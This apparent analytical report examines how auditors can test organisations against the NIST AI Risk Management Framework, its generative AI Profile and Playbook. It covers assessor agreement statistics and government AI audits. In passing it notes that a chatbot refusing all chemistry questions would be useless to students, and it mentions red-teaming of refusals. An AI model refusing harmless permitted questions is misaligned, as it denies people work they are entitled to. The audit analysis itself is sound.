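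Most of the remaining pages are tables of numbered actions. For example, the first action under GOVERN 1.1, numbered GV-1.1-001, is to "Align GAI [generative AI] development and use with applicable laws and regulations", including those on privacy and copyright. NIST tags each action with the risks it addresses, in this case data privacy, harmful bias and intellectual property.

A direct count gives 212 actions under 49 of the 72 subcategories.

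| Function | Actions | Subcategories with actions | Subcategories with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | 58 | 15 of 19 | 2.2, 2.3, 3.1, 5.2 |
| Map | 39 | 9 of 18 | 1.3–1.6, 3.1–3.3, 3.5, 4.2 |
| Measure | 72 | 16 of 22 | 1.2, 2.1, 2.4, 3.1, 4.1, 4.3 |
| Manage | 43 | 9 of 13 | 1.1, 1.2, 1.4, 2.1 |

The gaps reflect the NIST working group's focus on four topics: governance, testing before deployment, disclosure of incidents, and content provenance (tracing where content came from). NIST says it may add the missing subcategories later. For an auditor, the worst omissions are probably MAP 1.5, on risk tolerances, and MAP 1.6, on system requirements, because those are where a company would write down its pass marks. All four subcategories about the properties of the AI system itself (MEASURE 2.3, 2.5, 2.6 and 2.9) do have actions, 19 in total.

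Completing every action under a subcategory does not necessarily achieve the subcategory's outcome. MEASURE 2.5 calls for a demonstration that the system is valid and reliable, but a company could complete all six of its actions and still not know whether the system works. None of the actions is to test the system against a written requirement. One is to record human images, mentions of feelings and "cyborg imagery" in the system's interface.

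The risk tags are also an unreliable index. Eighteen actions have the confabulation tag, but NIST tagged MP-2.3-003, on fact-checking what a system generates, only with information integrity. An auditor who wanted every action on false output would therefore have to read the whole list. GV-1.4-002 has a tag, "Civil Rights violations", that is not one of the 12 risks.

### From more than 400 actions to 212

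The April 2024 draft had about twice as many actions as the final version. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New Actions to Implement President Biden’s Executive Order* listed 13 risks and more than 400 actions for the draft. In July, NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools* gave the final figures as 12 risks and "just over 200 actions". The number of risks may not have changed, because the law firm Hunton's *NIST Generative AI Profile Highlights Actions for Addressing Data Protection Risks* also counted 12 in the draft.

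At least one of the cuts may have removed something useful to auditors. A commenter on a forum post, *NIST Seeks Comments on Draft AI Guidance Documents*, cited a draft action on fail-safe mechanisms, numbered MS-2.6-008. The final list for MEASURE 2.6 ends at 007, though the subcategory still calls for a system that can "fail safely". NIST may have merged the draft action with MS-2.6-005, the closest remaining one, but that action is about recovering from errors and repairing them, which is not quite the same as failing safely.

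No revised or replacement Profile appears to exist as of early December 2026. Secure Controls Framework's *NIST IR 8477-Based Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)*, for the 2026.1 edition of that third-party control catalogue, still uses NIST AI 600-1. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a newer NIST draft released in December 2025, has a similar name but is a profile of the Cybersecurity Framework.

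The July 2024 Profile is becoming outdated. Only one of its 212 actions, MS-2.7-001, mentions autonomous agents, so a company that now gives long tasks to teams of agents would find little to adopt. There is also a plan to remove references to misinformation from the core framework. If NIST did the same in the Profile, the effect could be much larger, because about a third of the actions have the information integrity tag.

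### What the Playbook adds

The Playbook is an online companion to the whole framework, not just to its use with generative AI, and has an entry for every subcategory. Each entry explains the outcome, suggests actions, lists questions the organisation can answer in its documentation, and gives references. NIST intends the Profile to supplement this material.

GOVERN 1.1, on legal requirements, shows why an auditor would want both the Profile and the Playbook. The Profile's single action under it is to comply with the law. The Playbook's suggestions also include policies for training and retraining staff on legal matters. Training records would give an auditor some evidence of whether people "understand" the requirements, the hardest part of the subcategory to test.

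The Playbook also fills some of the gaps left by the Profile. NIST's *Measure*, the Playbook page for that function, suggests under MEASURE 1.1 that organisations "define acceptable limits for system performance". Under MEASURE 2.5 it recommends recording the conditions in which a system is meant to work, and using confidence intervals or similar methods to show how much its results vary. This is much closer to a test method than anything the Profile has for the same subcategory. Other entries are harder to test. For MANAGE 1.1, on whether to go ahead with a system, NIST suggests that organisations "consider trustworthiness characteristics", which they can do without leaving any record.

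The documentation questions would make a decent interview guide. One question under MEASURE 2.6 is whether the organisation made sure that independent third parties can audit the system. The answer is yes or no, and an auditor will find out fairly quickly if it is wrong. Many other questions begin "To what extent", so organisations are likely to respond with a description rather than an answer that could pass or fail. NIST also reuses questions. One about what testing the organisation has done to find errors appears, with small variations, under MEASURE 1.1, 2.3, 2.5 and 2.6, so a company could give the same answer to all four.

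### When an omitted action counts as a failure

The Playbook and the Profile are both optional. NIST says organisations may borrow as many or as few of the Playbook's suggestions as apply to them. In the Profile, NIST notes that some actions suit developers but not deployers (companies that use someone else's model), and it leaves each organisation to decide which actions apply.

If a company skips MS-2.6-002, which calls for assessing training data for problems such as bias, privacy violations and CBRN information, an auditor can record an exception only if the company has committed itself to that action, for instance in a policy, a contract or a public statement. The commitment makes the action one of the audit criteria. Without it, the auditor can test only the subcategory itself, though the omission may still be relevant evidence. For example, if a company has never tried to attack its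 own chatbot, an auditor might reasonably doubt that it has evaluated security under MEASURE 2.7, even if it never adopted the Profile's action on attack testing.

A company often couldn't keep a promise to carry out every action. A retailer that rents a language model can't inspect the training data if the developer won't disclose it, and according to NIST most developers do not disclose their specific data sources. SIIA (2024), a software trade association, also told NIST that many of the actions in the draft were designed for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most chatbots, and were less relevant to other generative AI. A company would do better to publish a list of the actions it has adopted, with its reasons for leaving out the others. An auditor could then test whether the company carried out the listed actions, and readers could judge its reasons for omitting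 the rest.

### Eleven actions, sorted by what an auditor could do with them

The eleven actions below come from all four functions and include ones on weapons, confabulation and testing before deployment. They illustrate the range but are not a random sample, so their proportions can't be generalized to the other 201.

| Action | In brief | What an auditor could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| **Checkable result** | | |
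| GV-1.3-003 | Make a plan to test for CBRN and hacking risks before developing highly capable models | Compare the plan's date with the start of training |
| GV-6.1-006 | Put clauses in contracts that let the company evaluate suppliers' generative AI processes | Read the contracts |
| MS-1.3-003 | Keep a model's developers out of the teams that run feedback exercises on it | Compare the names with project records |
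| MS-2.3-003 | Share results of pre-deployment tests with people such as those who approve releases | Find the message and its recipients |
| **Activity with no standard of quality** | | |
| MP-2.3-003 | Use and document fact-checking techniques | Confirm that some exist, but not that they are good enough |
| MS-2.5-003 | Review and verify sources and citations in the system's output | Confirm that someone checked, but not that they checked enough |
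| MG-3.1-004 | Take "reasonable measures" to review training data for CBRN information | Describe the measures, then argue about "reasonable" |
| **Needs a threshold** | | |
| GV-1.3-002 | Set minimum thresholds and use them in deciding whether to deploy | Test against the company's own figures |
| MP-4.1-005 | Set policies on the collection and "minimum quality" of data | Find the policy, then look for a definition of quality |
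| MS-2.6-006 | Verify that the system "properly" handles requests that could help with cyber-attacks or weapons | Nothing firm until the company defines "properly" |
| MG-2.4-004 | Set criteria for switching a system off, based on risk tolerances | Check past events against the company's criteria |

Even the checkable actions are not fully specified. NIST doesn't define "highly capable" in GV-1.3-003, so a company could decide that its model falls just short and needs no plan. MS-2.3-003 requires the tests to take place before deployment but doesn't require the company to share the results by then. A memo sent to the head of product a week after launch would arguably count, although it would come too late to help decide whether to launch. An auditor and client could fix both problems by adding a definition and a deadline.

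MS-2.5-003, which covers verifying citations, is one of the more concrete actions on confabulation. Suppose a company sells a tool that drafts legal memos. One reviewer might check only that each cited case exists, while another reads the case to see whether it supports the argument. The second check is much slower and will find more errors, but either reviewer could say they had verified the citations, whether they looked at 20 memos or 2,000. NIST also doesn't say what should happen if a tenth of the citations turn out to be invented.

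Testing the actions on weapons takes more expertise, which an auditor can hire. It also requires somebody at the company to decide how many dangerous answers, and how many needless refusals, are too many, because the auditor can't make that decision. A model that refused every question about chemistry would handle malicious requests very safely but be no use to a chemistry student. One assessor might accept it under MS-2.6-006, and another might say that refusing harmless questions isn't "proper" handling.

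GV-1.3-002 is probably the most useful action on the list for an auditor, because a company that adopts it has to write the thresholds that MEASURE 2.5 and 2.6 lack. The auditor can then check whether the company set the thresholds before testing, whether the results met them, and whether any manager overrode them. But each company still chooses its own thresholds, so audit verdicts on two companies would be no easier to compare.

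An auditor can't simply rely on accepted practice where NIST is silent, either. In an appendix to the Profile, NIST warns that current methods of testing generative AI before deployment "may be inadequate" or may not match the conditions of real use. For example, a good score on a professional licensing exam doesn't guarantee that a system is reliable in that profession. Action MS-2.12-003 is to measure or estimate the environmental impact of generative AI, but NIST says there is no agreed method for estimating it, so two honest assessors could produce quite different figures for the same model.

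### MEASURE 2.6 from the core to the Profile

A hypothetical pharmacy chain has a chatbot that answers customers' questions about medicines. The chain rents the underlying model and has fine-tuned it (trained it further) on its own product information. An auditor has to plan a test of MEASURE 2.6, the subcategory on safety.

The core text gives the auditor the outcome's five parts as headings for the plan, and little else.

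The Playbook suggests further kinds of test, such as putting the system under stress (for example, heavy load) and testing it under conditions like those of past incidents and near misses. It also suggests recording the range of conditions in which the system has failed safely, and continually comparing results with the risk tolerance. The auditor can go through the incident log and look for a matching test for each incident. For example, if the chatbot once gave an adult dose for a child, the company should be able to produce a test based on that mistake.

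The Profile adds dangers specific to generative AI. Under MS-2.6-006 and MS-2.6-007, the auditor would check whether the chatbot refuses to help someone misuse a medicine to hurt another person, and whether rewording the request gets around the refusal. MS-2.6-003 covers fine-tuning, but it has the company re-evaluate a fine-tuned model's safety features only when the risk exceeds its tolerance, which the company may not know until it has evaluated the model. Two other actions are more useful, though an auditor who looked only under MEASURE 2.6 would miss them. MANAGE 3.1 includes reassessing risks after any fine-tuning, and MEASURE 2.7 includes verifying that fine-tuning has not weakened the safeguards.

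| Part of the test plan | Core | Playbook | Profile | What the pharmacy must still supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What to test | Safety and safe failure | Stress, extreme conditions, past incidents | Malicious requests, ways around safeguards | Scenarios about medicines |
| Population | None | Past incidents, for one kind of test | Broad types of misuse | For example, all customer questions in the last quarter |
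| Sample | None | None | None | A number and a method of selection |
| Frequency | "Regularly" | Real-time monitoring, ongoing comparison | "Regularly" | For example, monthly and before each release |
| Pass mark | The company's risk tolerance | The same | "Properly handle" | A limit on dangerous answers |

The missing sample size could easily change the verdict. Suppose the pharmacy tolerates one dangerous answer in 1,000, but the chatbot actually gives one in 200, five times the limit. An auditor who tests 100 randomly chosen questions has about a 61% chance (0.995^100) of seeing no dangerous answers. An auditor who tests 3,000 is almost certain to see some. The two auditors would probably reach different conclusions about the chatbot even though both followed everything NIST wrote.

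If the larger sample contained no dangerous answers, the auditor could be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 1,000. But a chatbot with half the permitted rate would answer all 3,000 questions without a dangerous answer only about 22% of the time, so requiring a perfect score would usually reject it. The pharmacy would have to choose between a bigger sample and a greater risk of rejecting a chatbot that is within its limit.

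This arithmetic does not work for attempts to get around the safeguards, because there is no natural population of attempts from which to draw a random sample. The result depends on who is trying and for how long. NIST acknowledges that the quality of such testing, known as red-teaming, depends on the team's background and expertise. The test plan would therefore have to specify the testers' qualifications, hours and access to the system, none of which NIST sets.

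With all of that added, the pharmacy's control objective might require a pharmacist to grade the chatbot's answers to 3,000 randomly selected customer questions before each release, and the company to block the release if any answer is dangerous. An auditor could test this by checking the dates, redrawing the sample and having a second pharmacist grade the same answers, although the two pharmacists might disagree about which ones are dangerous.

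## Studies of whether assessors agree

Two auditors reading the same policies might disagree about whether a company meets GOVERN 2.1, just as two pharmacists grading the same chatbot answers might disagree about which ones are dangerous. Researchers can measure how often assessors disagree by giving several of them the same evidence and comparing their verdicts.

### How to measure agreement

Suppose two assessors separately rate one company on all 72 subcategories, marking each as "met" or "not met".

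| | Second assessor: met | Second assessor: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assessor: met | 50 | 8 | 58 |
| First assessor: not met | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| Total | 58 | 14 | 72 |

The two assessors agree on 56 of the 72 subcategories, or 78%. An assessor who marked every subcategory "met" without opening a file would agree with either of them more often, on 58 subcategories, or 81%.

Cohen's kappa deals with this problem by removing the agreement that chance alone would produce. Each assessor said "met" for 80.6% of the items (58 of 72). If both had handed out verdicts at random in those proportions, they would both have said "met" on 64.9% of the items (0.806 × 0.806) and both "not met" on 3.8% (0.194 × 0.194). They would therefore have agreed on 68.7% of the items without looking at any evidence. Kappa compares how far they beat that figure with how far they could have beaten it:

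kappa = (0.778 − 0.687) / (1 − 0.687) = 0.091 / 0.313 ≈ 0.29

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The assessor who never opened a file would get 0. The two diligent assessors score poorly because they often disagree about failures, the results a customer would most want to know about. When one of them marks an item "not met", the other agrees in only 6 of 14 cases.

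Kappa also depends on how common each verdict is. If the assessors still split on 16 items but their 56 agreements were half "met" and half "not met", chance agreement would fall to 50% and kappa would rise to 0.56. Some researchers prefer Gwet's coefficient, whose estimate of chance agreement is lower when most items get the same verdict. It gives about 0.68 for the original table. A study should therefore publish the counts as well as the coefficient. The PCAOB's phrase "reasonably consistent" doesn't come with a numerical pass mark.

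None of these statistics measures comparability between companies.

### The missing study

The most direct evidence would be a study in which several assessors rated the same organisation on AI RMF subcategories, but none appears to exist as of early December 2026, nearly four years after NIST released the framework. Assessors would probably agree more often on MEASURE 2.1, which is about test records, than on GOVERN 4.1, which is about a safety-first mindset, but this prediction rests only on the wording of the subcategories.

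The "High" rating for assessor dependence in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* is not evidence of whether assessors agree, because it is only the researchers' judgement, and they rated their own framework "Low". Commercial attestations don't provide that evidence either, since a company would normally hire only one assessor. Nor do disagreements between published mappings to other standards, which concern the meaning of the text, not the state of a company.

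A useful study would need more than one company. With the 72 verdicts in the example, the 95% confidence interval for kappa runs from roughly 0.02 to 0.56, which covers everything from near-useless to fairly good. Ten companies with similar results would narrow it to about 0.21 to 0.37, if the verdicts were independent of one another. (They wouldn't be entirely, because a company with poor records would do badly on many subcategories at once.)

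The researchers would also have to choose whether to give every assessor the same file or let each gather evidence separately. Using the same file isolates the effect of the wording. Having assessors gather their own evidence is closer to a real audit, where one may interview an engineer the other never meets, and would probably produce more disagreement.

### Assessment tools that draw on the AI RMF

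The 60-statement questionnaire in *Evolving AI Risk Management* is the closest thing to a scoring manual for the framework. An evaluator gives each statement a score from 1 to 5, based on three judgements:

- Coverage: how much of the relevant AI RMF material the company's activities address.
- Robustness: whether the work is regular, systematic, adaptable and well resourced, with trained staff and involvement from across the company.
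- Input diversity: whether the company gets input from many kinds of people inside and outside it.

The evaluator rates each of these low (one point), medium (two points) or high (three points). A total of three points gives a score of 1, four or five gives 2, six or seven gives 3, eight gives 4, and nine gives 5.

Suppose two evaluators assess how a company checks its hiring software for bias. One rates coverage high, robustness medium and input diversity low, while the other rates them medium, low and high. Both reach six points and a score of 3, although they disagree on every judgement. A study that compared only the final scores would count this as perfect agreement. The scoring can also magnify differences. If one evaluator rates everything medium and another rates everything one step higher, their scores are 3 and 5.

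The researchers tried out the model with startup leaders, investors and AI ethics experts, including members of the NIST team that developed the AI RMF. They used the feedback to make the model clearer and easier to use, but did not test its reliability. They described subjectivity in evaluations as "a feature, not a bug" and expected "vast variations in evaluator behaviors", partly because evaluators might disagree about what counts as evidence.

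That position is reasonable for a tool meant to help companies improve, especially since evaluators must give the evidence and reasoning for each score. It fits less well with the researchers' other hope, that a widely accepted framework will make organisations easier to compare. They planned to record groups using the model, find out which evidence typically earned which score, and write firmer guidance. No results from those trials appear to be public. So the study shows that people can turn the AI RMF into a scoring system, but not that two evaluators would produce similar scores.

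*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent tool, a prototype that outside assessors use to grade individual AI systems. It includes an interview guide, a report template and a matrix of good practice with four levels (Lagging, Basic, Intermediate and Industry-Leading). Assessors grade both the company's process for building the system and the outcomes of that process. The researchers used the AI RMF to help identify the people and stages of development to cover, but assessors do not grade the framework's subcategories.

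The level descriptions are more specific than most AI RMF outcomes, but the boundaries between levels can still be vague. For example, a system's suitability for the organisation is "Basic" if the system aligns with "some" existing best practices and "somewhat" fits the business model, and "Intermediate" if it aligns with "most" practices and "mostly" fits. Two assessors could easily disagree about a system that follows about half of the practices.

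Two members of the research team piloted the prototype on a private firm's tool for tagging business documents, interviewing four people, and on a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, interviewing seven. The pilots revealed problems, such as the document tool's team not consulting its intended users enough at the start. One interviewee described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". But Kim and colleagues did not collect data on outcomes, such as records of how well the models performed, so the pilots barely tested the grading of outcomes, which is half of what the matrix is supposed to do.

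The researchers also did not report whether two assessors would choose the same levels. The "substantial agreement" they mention is between two of the researchers when labelling themes in three interview transcripts. They separately interviewed six experts after giving each a ten-minute presentation. Three of the six thought that errors could arise from assessors' skills, from inconsistent judgement between professionals, or from not knowing in advance what information an assessment would need. Two others did not think the process was prone to error. None of the six had used the prototype, so their opinions are useful warnings but weak evidence of how often assessors would disagree.

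The pilots did reveal a practical source of inconsistency. Three successive teams had worked on the housing tool, and one of its users struggled to answer questions about work from long ago. Two assessors who interviewed different people about the tool might reach different verdicts even if they interpreted every line of the matrix the same way.

Researchers led from the University of California, Berkeley have written more specific guidance for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, organise it by AI RMF subcategory and treat eleven subcategories as high priorities:

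| Function | High-priority subcategories |
|---|---|
| Govern | 2.1, 4.2 |
| Map | 1.1, 1.5, 5.1 |
| Measure | 1.1, 3.2 |
| Manage | 1.1, 1.3, 2.3, 2.4 |

The profile's guidance on these subcategories is meant as the minimum for its users. That gives an assessor a narrower and more definite scope than the AI RMF as a whole. The guidance also makes MAP 1.5 more demanding, because it calls for developers to set risk tolerances that prevent unacceptable risks, rather than only document whatever tolerances they choose.

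The current version of the guidance appears to be 1.1, from January 2025. Barrett and colleagues moved its retrospective test, which applies the draft guidance to newer foundation models, into a separate document. Such a test uses public information about leading models, so it can show whether the guidance is specific enough to apply to real developers and what information those developers haven't disclosed. It is weaker evidence about whether auditors could apply the guidance, because Barrett and colleagues wrote both the guidance and the test and presumably know what each line means.

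Public information is also limited because the profile allows developers to leave sensitive details, such as security vulnerabilities, out of public documents, especially if auditors can see those details. An outsider might therefore find no evidence for an outcome that an auditor with access would consider met, even if both are competent and judge the evidence they have correctly.

### Measured agreement on similar tasks

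A few studies have measured agreement on tasks that resemble parts of an AI RMF audit. The most relevant is a small test in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*. Two assessors scored 15 security controls, such as vulnerability scanning and incident planning, from 0 to 3 in two open-source AI projects, KServe and vLLM. Both assessors used the same frozen copy of each project and the same list of acceptable files.

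Even under these conditions, the assessors gave the same score in only 18 of 30 cases (60%), for a kappa of 0.41. Their scores were within one level of each other in 29 cases. Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.58 or 0.73, depending on how heavily the formula penalises larger gaps.

The 60% agreement rate may somewhat overstate the rubric's reliability. In nine of the 18 agreements, both assessors gave a zero, mostly because there was nothing to find. In the other 21 cases, where at least one assessor gave a score above zero, they agreed nine times, or 43%. But many of the disagreements would not affect a simple pass or fail. If a score of 2 were a pass, the assessors would have reached different verdicts in five of the 30 cases.

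The largest disagreement was over KServe's vulnerability scanning, which one assessor scored 0 and the other 2. According to the researchers, disagreements clustered where a project described a practice in its documentation but had no separate file proving it happened. For scanning, the question was whether a description was enough or the project had to run the scan automatically before accepting new code. An auditor would face the same question under many of the AI RMF's process outcomes when a company has a well-written procedure but little evidence that anybody follows it.

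Agreement would probably be lower on the AI RMF itself. From their full list of 62 controls, the researchers chose 15 that an assessor could check from public files. They left out controls whose evidence would be in places such as internal review records and incident exercises, where much of the evidence for the Govern function would be. The AI RMF also has no scoring rubric or list of acceptable files. Still, two assessors and two projects are a very small sample, and an auditor with full access to a company could resolve some ambiguities by asking.

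More detailed questions can produce much better agreement. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol that lets AI agents make payments, eight participants from universities and industry rated the severity of possible attacks. After two practice examples, each participant answered 21 narrower questions about every attack, and a fixed formula converted the answers into an overall severity band. The bands matched those from an earlier rater in 111 of 120 cases (92.5%).

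This result suggests that auditors could improve an AI RMF audit by asking a series of narrower questions and combining the answers by a rule set in advance, instead of asking whether a system is "safe". But the 92.5% is raw agreement with one earlier rater, and broad bands can hide differences in the underlying answers. The questionnaire also described the setting of each attack to participants, whereas an auditor of a real company would have to establish those facts first.

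Better questions may not help when experts disagree about what good performance is. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated AI responses for safety in mental health. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when differences in scores come from the responses rather than the raters. For a single rater, it was below 0.40 on every factor, a level the researchers call poor. On boundaries and ethical disclaimers, it was 0.087. Another statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, was −0.203 for that factor, which means the experts agreed less than chance would predict.

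The experts disagreed most on the items with the highest stakes, and when one expert scored high, others tended to score low. The researchers concluded that the experts held different views about what an AI system should do for someone in distress. More training in the rubric would probably not have resolved those differences.

The comparison with auditing is loose, because the study had only three experts, and they graded responses rather than auditing an organisation. The finding matters most for MEASURE 2.6, on safety. If a company deploys a mental-health chatbot without deciding, for example, when it should stop giving advice and direct the user to a clinician, an auditor's verdict may depend on which expert the auditor hires. If the company put its decision in writing, the auditor could test the chatbot against it, though other clinicians might still think the decision was wrong.

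### Inspectors general and the Cybersecurity Framework

US government assessors have for years rated agencies on outcomes from a NIST framework. Under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act, each agency's inspector general, an independent watchdog, assesses the agency's security programme every year. The inspectors general use detailed metrics organised by the five functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework: Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover.

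Inspectors rate each function on five levels. At level 1, the agency improvises. At level 2 it has written policies, and at level 3 it follows them consistently. At level 4 it also measures how well they work, and at level 5 it keeps improving them as threats change. The inspector then rates the whole programme "effective" or "not effective". Level 4 is normally the threshold. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, strongly encouraged inspectors to call a programme effective if at least three of the five functions reached it, but let them use their discretion.

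GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022) examined the resulting ratings for 23 civilian agencies in fiscal year 2020. Six of them show the problem:

| Agency | Identify | Protect | Detect | Respond | Recover | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental Protection Agency | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | Effective |
| Energy | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | Effective |
| Treasury | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | Not effective |
| Justice | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | Not effective |
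| Homeland Security | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 | Effective |
| Office of Personnel Management | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 | Not effective |

The Departments of Energy and the Treasury had identical ratings on all five functions but opposite overall results. The Department of Justice matched the Environmental Protection Agency on three functions and scored higher on the other two, yet only the Environmental Protection Agency was rated "effective" overall.

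The inspectors departed from OMB's rule for largely different reasons. Energy's inspector considered all of the office's work that year and had found no systemic problems. The Environmental Protection Agency's inspector decided that level 3 was good enough and did not test for higher levels. Homeland Security's inspector relied on raw metric scores instead of the published ratings.

The overall rating matched OMB's formula for 20 of the 23 agencies, counting from GAO's table. All the exceptions favoured the agency, and they accounted for three of the seven "effective" ratings, so a reader would often have been wrong to assume that an "effective" agency had met the formula.

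The scope of an assessment also affected ratings. Homeland Security's rating for Identify rose from level 1 to level 4 in one year. Its inspector attributed the earlier low ratings partly to a decision to let the Coast Guard report its security to the Defense Department instead. The next year's ratings excluded the Coast Guard and improved. A company could similarly raise its AI RMF ratings by leaving its most troublesome AI system out of the audit.

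These ratings are better evidence about comparability than about assessor consistency. Only one inspector general rated each agency, so nobody can calculate a kappa from the ratings or tell whether Treasury's inspector general would have given Energy the same 3s. However, assessors combined similar results in different ways even though they used the same metrics and five defined levels. The AI RMF has no official maturity levels and no rule for combining results, so its assessors would have even more room to differ.

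According to GAO's *Federal Information Security*, OMB and its partners responded to an earlier recommendation by developing a standard evaluation guide to make the inspectors' reporting consistent and comparable. The guide was not enough to fix the problem, and in 2022 GAO recommended that OMB also specify when inspectors may depart from its method and replace the two-way overall rating with a more precise scale.

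OMB rejected both at first. It argued that agencies have different missions and resources, and that prescribing when inspectors could adapt the standard might limit their independence. Officials from the inspectors' own council worried that listing the permitted exceptions would turn the evaluations into compliance exercises. Much the same arguments favour a flexible AI RMF, and they have some merit, since a small science agency and the Department of Homeland Security face different threats. GAO replied that it wanted clearer instructions about using discretion and was not trying to reduce that discretion.

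OMB came to agree with the first recommendation in December 2023. Its 2025 guidance encouraged a single method, and GAO closed the recommendation, saying that this "should" make ratings more consistent, but reported no measurement showing that it had. Under the new method, inspectors are also supposed to base their evaluations on each agency's own risk tolerance and threats. This may well make ratings of individual agencies more sensible, but two agencies with different tolerances could still get the same rating for quite different levels of security.

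The inspectors' council later found that the share of agencies with effective programmes stayed at about 60% from fiscal year 2020 to 2023 (CIGIE, 2024). This doesn't settle whether inspectors agree, because the share could also stay stable if their disagreements offset each other.

The second recommendation was still open in August 2026, and OMB has told GAO it does not plan to act on it. An agency that improvises its security can therefore still get the same "not effective" rating as one that consistently follows its policies but falls just short of the threshold.

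## Audits and attestations carried out against the framework

Government auditors have begun to examine how public bodies use AI. In three recent audits, they relied mainly on other criteria that were more definite than the AI RMF. Several companies have announced that an outside firm assessed them against the AI RMF, but they published too little for a reader to tell which subcategories they met.

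### Government audits

The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) Office of Inspector General examined all 82 AI uses that the department had in operation. Its report, *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026), draws its criteria from a 2025 OMB memorandum, federal law and the department's own regulations. The inspectors also reviewed NIST standards for requirements that applied to the department, but the text of the findings does not cite any AI RMF subcategory.

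Here are four of the findings, with the subcategory that comes closest to each. The matches are approximate.

| Finding | Criterion | Closest AI RMF subcategory |
|---|---|---|
| 73 of the 82 AI uses had no authorisation before they went into operation | Department rule: every IT system needs one | MANAGE 1.1, on deciding whether to go ahead |
| The department had no generative AI policy | OMB deadline of 29 December 2025 | GOVERN 1.4, on transparent policies |
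| The inspectors could not verify that the AI inventory was complete | Department rule: inventories must be current, complete and accurate | GOVERN 1.6, on mechanisms for an inventory |
| For a sample of eight uses, the department had not performed or documented the required reviews of whether they were high-impact | OMB requirement to identify such uses | MAP 5.1, on the likelihood and size of impacts |

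Once a year, the department asked the people responsible for AI uses to report them, and it published the results. This satisfied OMB's requirement to publish an inventory annually but not the department's own rule, because an inventory that depends entirely on self-reporting can easily miss some uses. An auditor applying GOVERN 1.6 would ask whether "mechanisms are in place" to inventory AI systems, and a yearly request is a mechanism. The department could well have passed, depending on whether the auditor thought it had put enough resources into the inventory.

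Definite criteria can be easy to audit without testing whether a system works. An authorisation to operate, for example, is a senior official's decision to let a system run and accept the risk. The inspectors could count these decisions with little argument, but the count doesn't show whether any of the 82 uses gives correct answers.

The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general also held the department to its existing commitments. According to Nextgov's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds* (2025), the findings rested mainly on the department's failure to carry out parts of its 2020 AI strategy. The inspector general identified 20 areas for improvement.

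Internal auditors in Fort Worth, Texas, took a similar approach in the city's *Artificial Intelligence Audit* (2026). They surveyed 27 city departments, interviewed staff and watched employees use AI tools. Eighteen departments used AI, five said they did not, and four did not reply. The auditors compared practice with the city's own AI policy and found no exceptions. Their account of the method and results doesn't mention the AI RMF.

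The Fort Worth auditors also found that employees could still find the 2023 policy in February 2026, two months after the city had replaced it, and that the policy was not among the rules that staff must formally accept. Neither problem violated the policy, but an auditor testing GOVERN 2.1, which covers whether people are clear about their roles, would probably have given both more weight. A city that writes its own criteria can make them easy to meet, just as a company can when it sets its own risk tolerance.

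A more direct test of the AI RMF may be coming. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Audit of HHS Governance of Artificial Intelligence* announces an audit of the Department of Health and Human Services and lists the AI RMF among "Federal requirements", although the framework is voluntary. If the auditors use it as criteria, they will have to decide which subcategories apply to the department and what counts as meeting each one. Their reasoning would be useful to others.

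San José, California, used the AI RMF in a way closer to what NIST intended. In a case study on NIST's website, the city describes reviewing its own AI governance against the framework. The city already assessed the impact of riskier proposals and kept a public register of approved systems, but the review still found four important gaps. A self-assessment like this can be useful even if another reviewer would have found a different number of gaps, because the city wanted ideas for improvement rather than a verdict outsiders could rely on.

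### Opinions, findings and advice

KPMG's *Advancing Governance Innovation and Risk Management for Artificial Intelligence (AI)* suggests three ways for federal agencies to check their AI "using NIST criteria": a performance audit, an evaluation under the inspectors general's own quality standards, or agreed-upon procedures. The Fort Worth audit was a performance audit, and the USDA inspection followed the inspectors general's standards. Companies that want outside scrutiny usually choose from slightly different options.

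| Form | What the reader gets | Who decides how much testing is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Examination | An opinion, with reasonable assurance | The practitioner |
| Review | A more modest conclusion, with limited assurance | The practitioner |
| Agreed-upon procedures | A list of tests and what each one found, with no opinion | The parties who agreed on the tests |
| Advisory assessment | Advice, a list of gaps or a maturity rating | The client and the consultant |

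Agreed-upon procedures look like a good fit for the AI RMF because the practitioner doesn't have to say whether the company met a vaguely worded outcome. But the PCAOB's *Agreed-Upon Procedures Engagements* requires the practitioner to be independent and to expect the procedures to produce "reasonably consistent findings". The procedures can't be "overly subjective", and the practitioner can't describe them with loose terms such as "general review" or "check" unless the parties define those terms.

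Under GOVERN 2.2, for example, an organisation trains its staff and partners in AI risk management well enough for them to do their jobs in line with its policies. To give an opinion, an examiner would have to decide whether the training is good enough, and another examiner might disagree.

Suppose a bank and one of its business customers agree on a procedure for a practitioner to follow. The practitioner will compare the list of everyone who had permission to release an AI model on 30 June with the bank's training records, and report anyone who had not completed a named course in the previous twelve months. The practitioner finds 240 people on the list and no record of the course for 11 of them. A second practitioner would get the same numbers unless one of them made a mistake.

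The customer now has a reliable fact about attendance but has to interpret it, because the practitioner does not say whether 11 is too many or whether the course was any good. The list might leave out contractors, although GOVERN 2.2 covers partners too, and the practitioner has no duty to look beyond the agreed procedure. The parties could not simply add a test of whether the 240 people are now competent, which is the purpose of the training, because the PCAOB gives "evaluating the competency or objectivity of another party" as an example of an inappropriate procedure.

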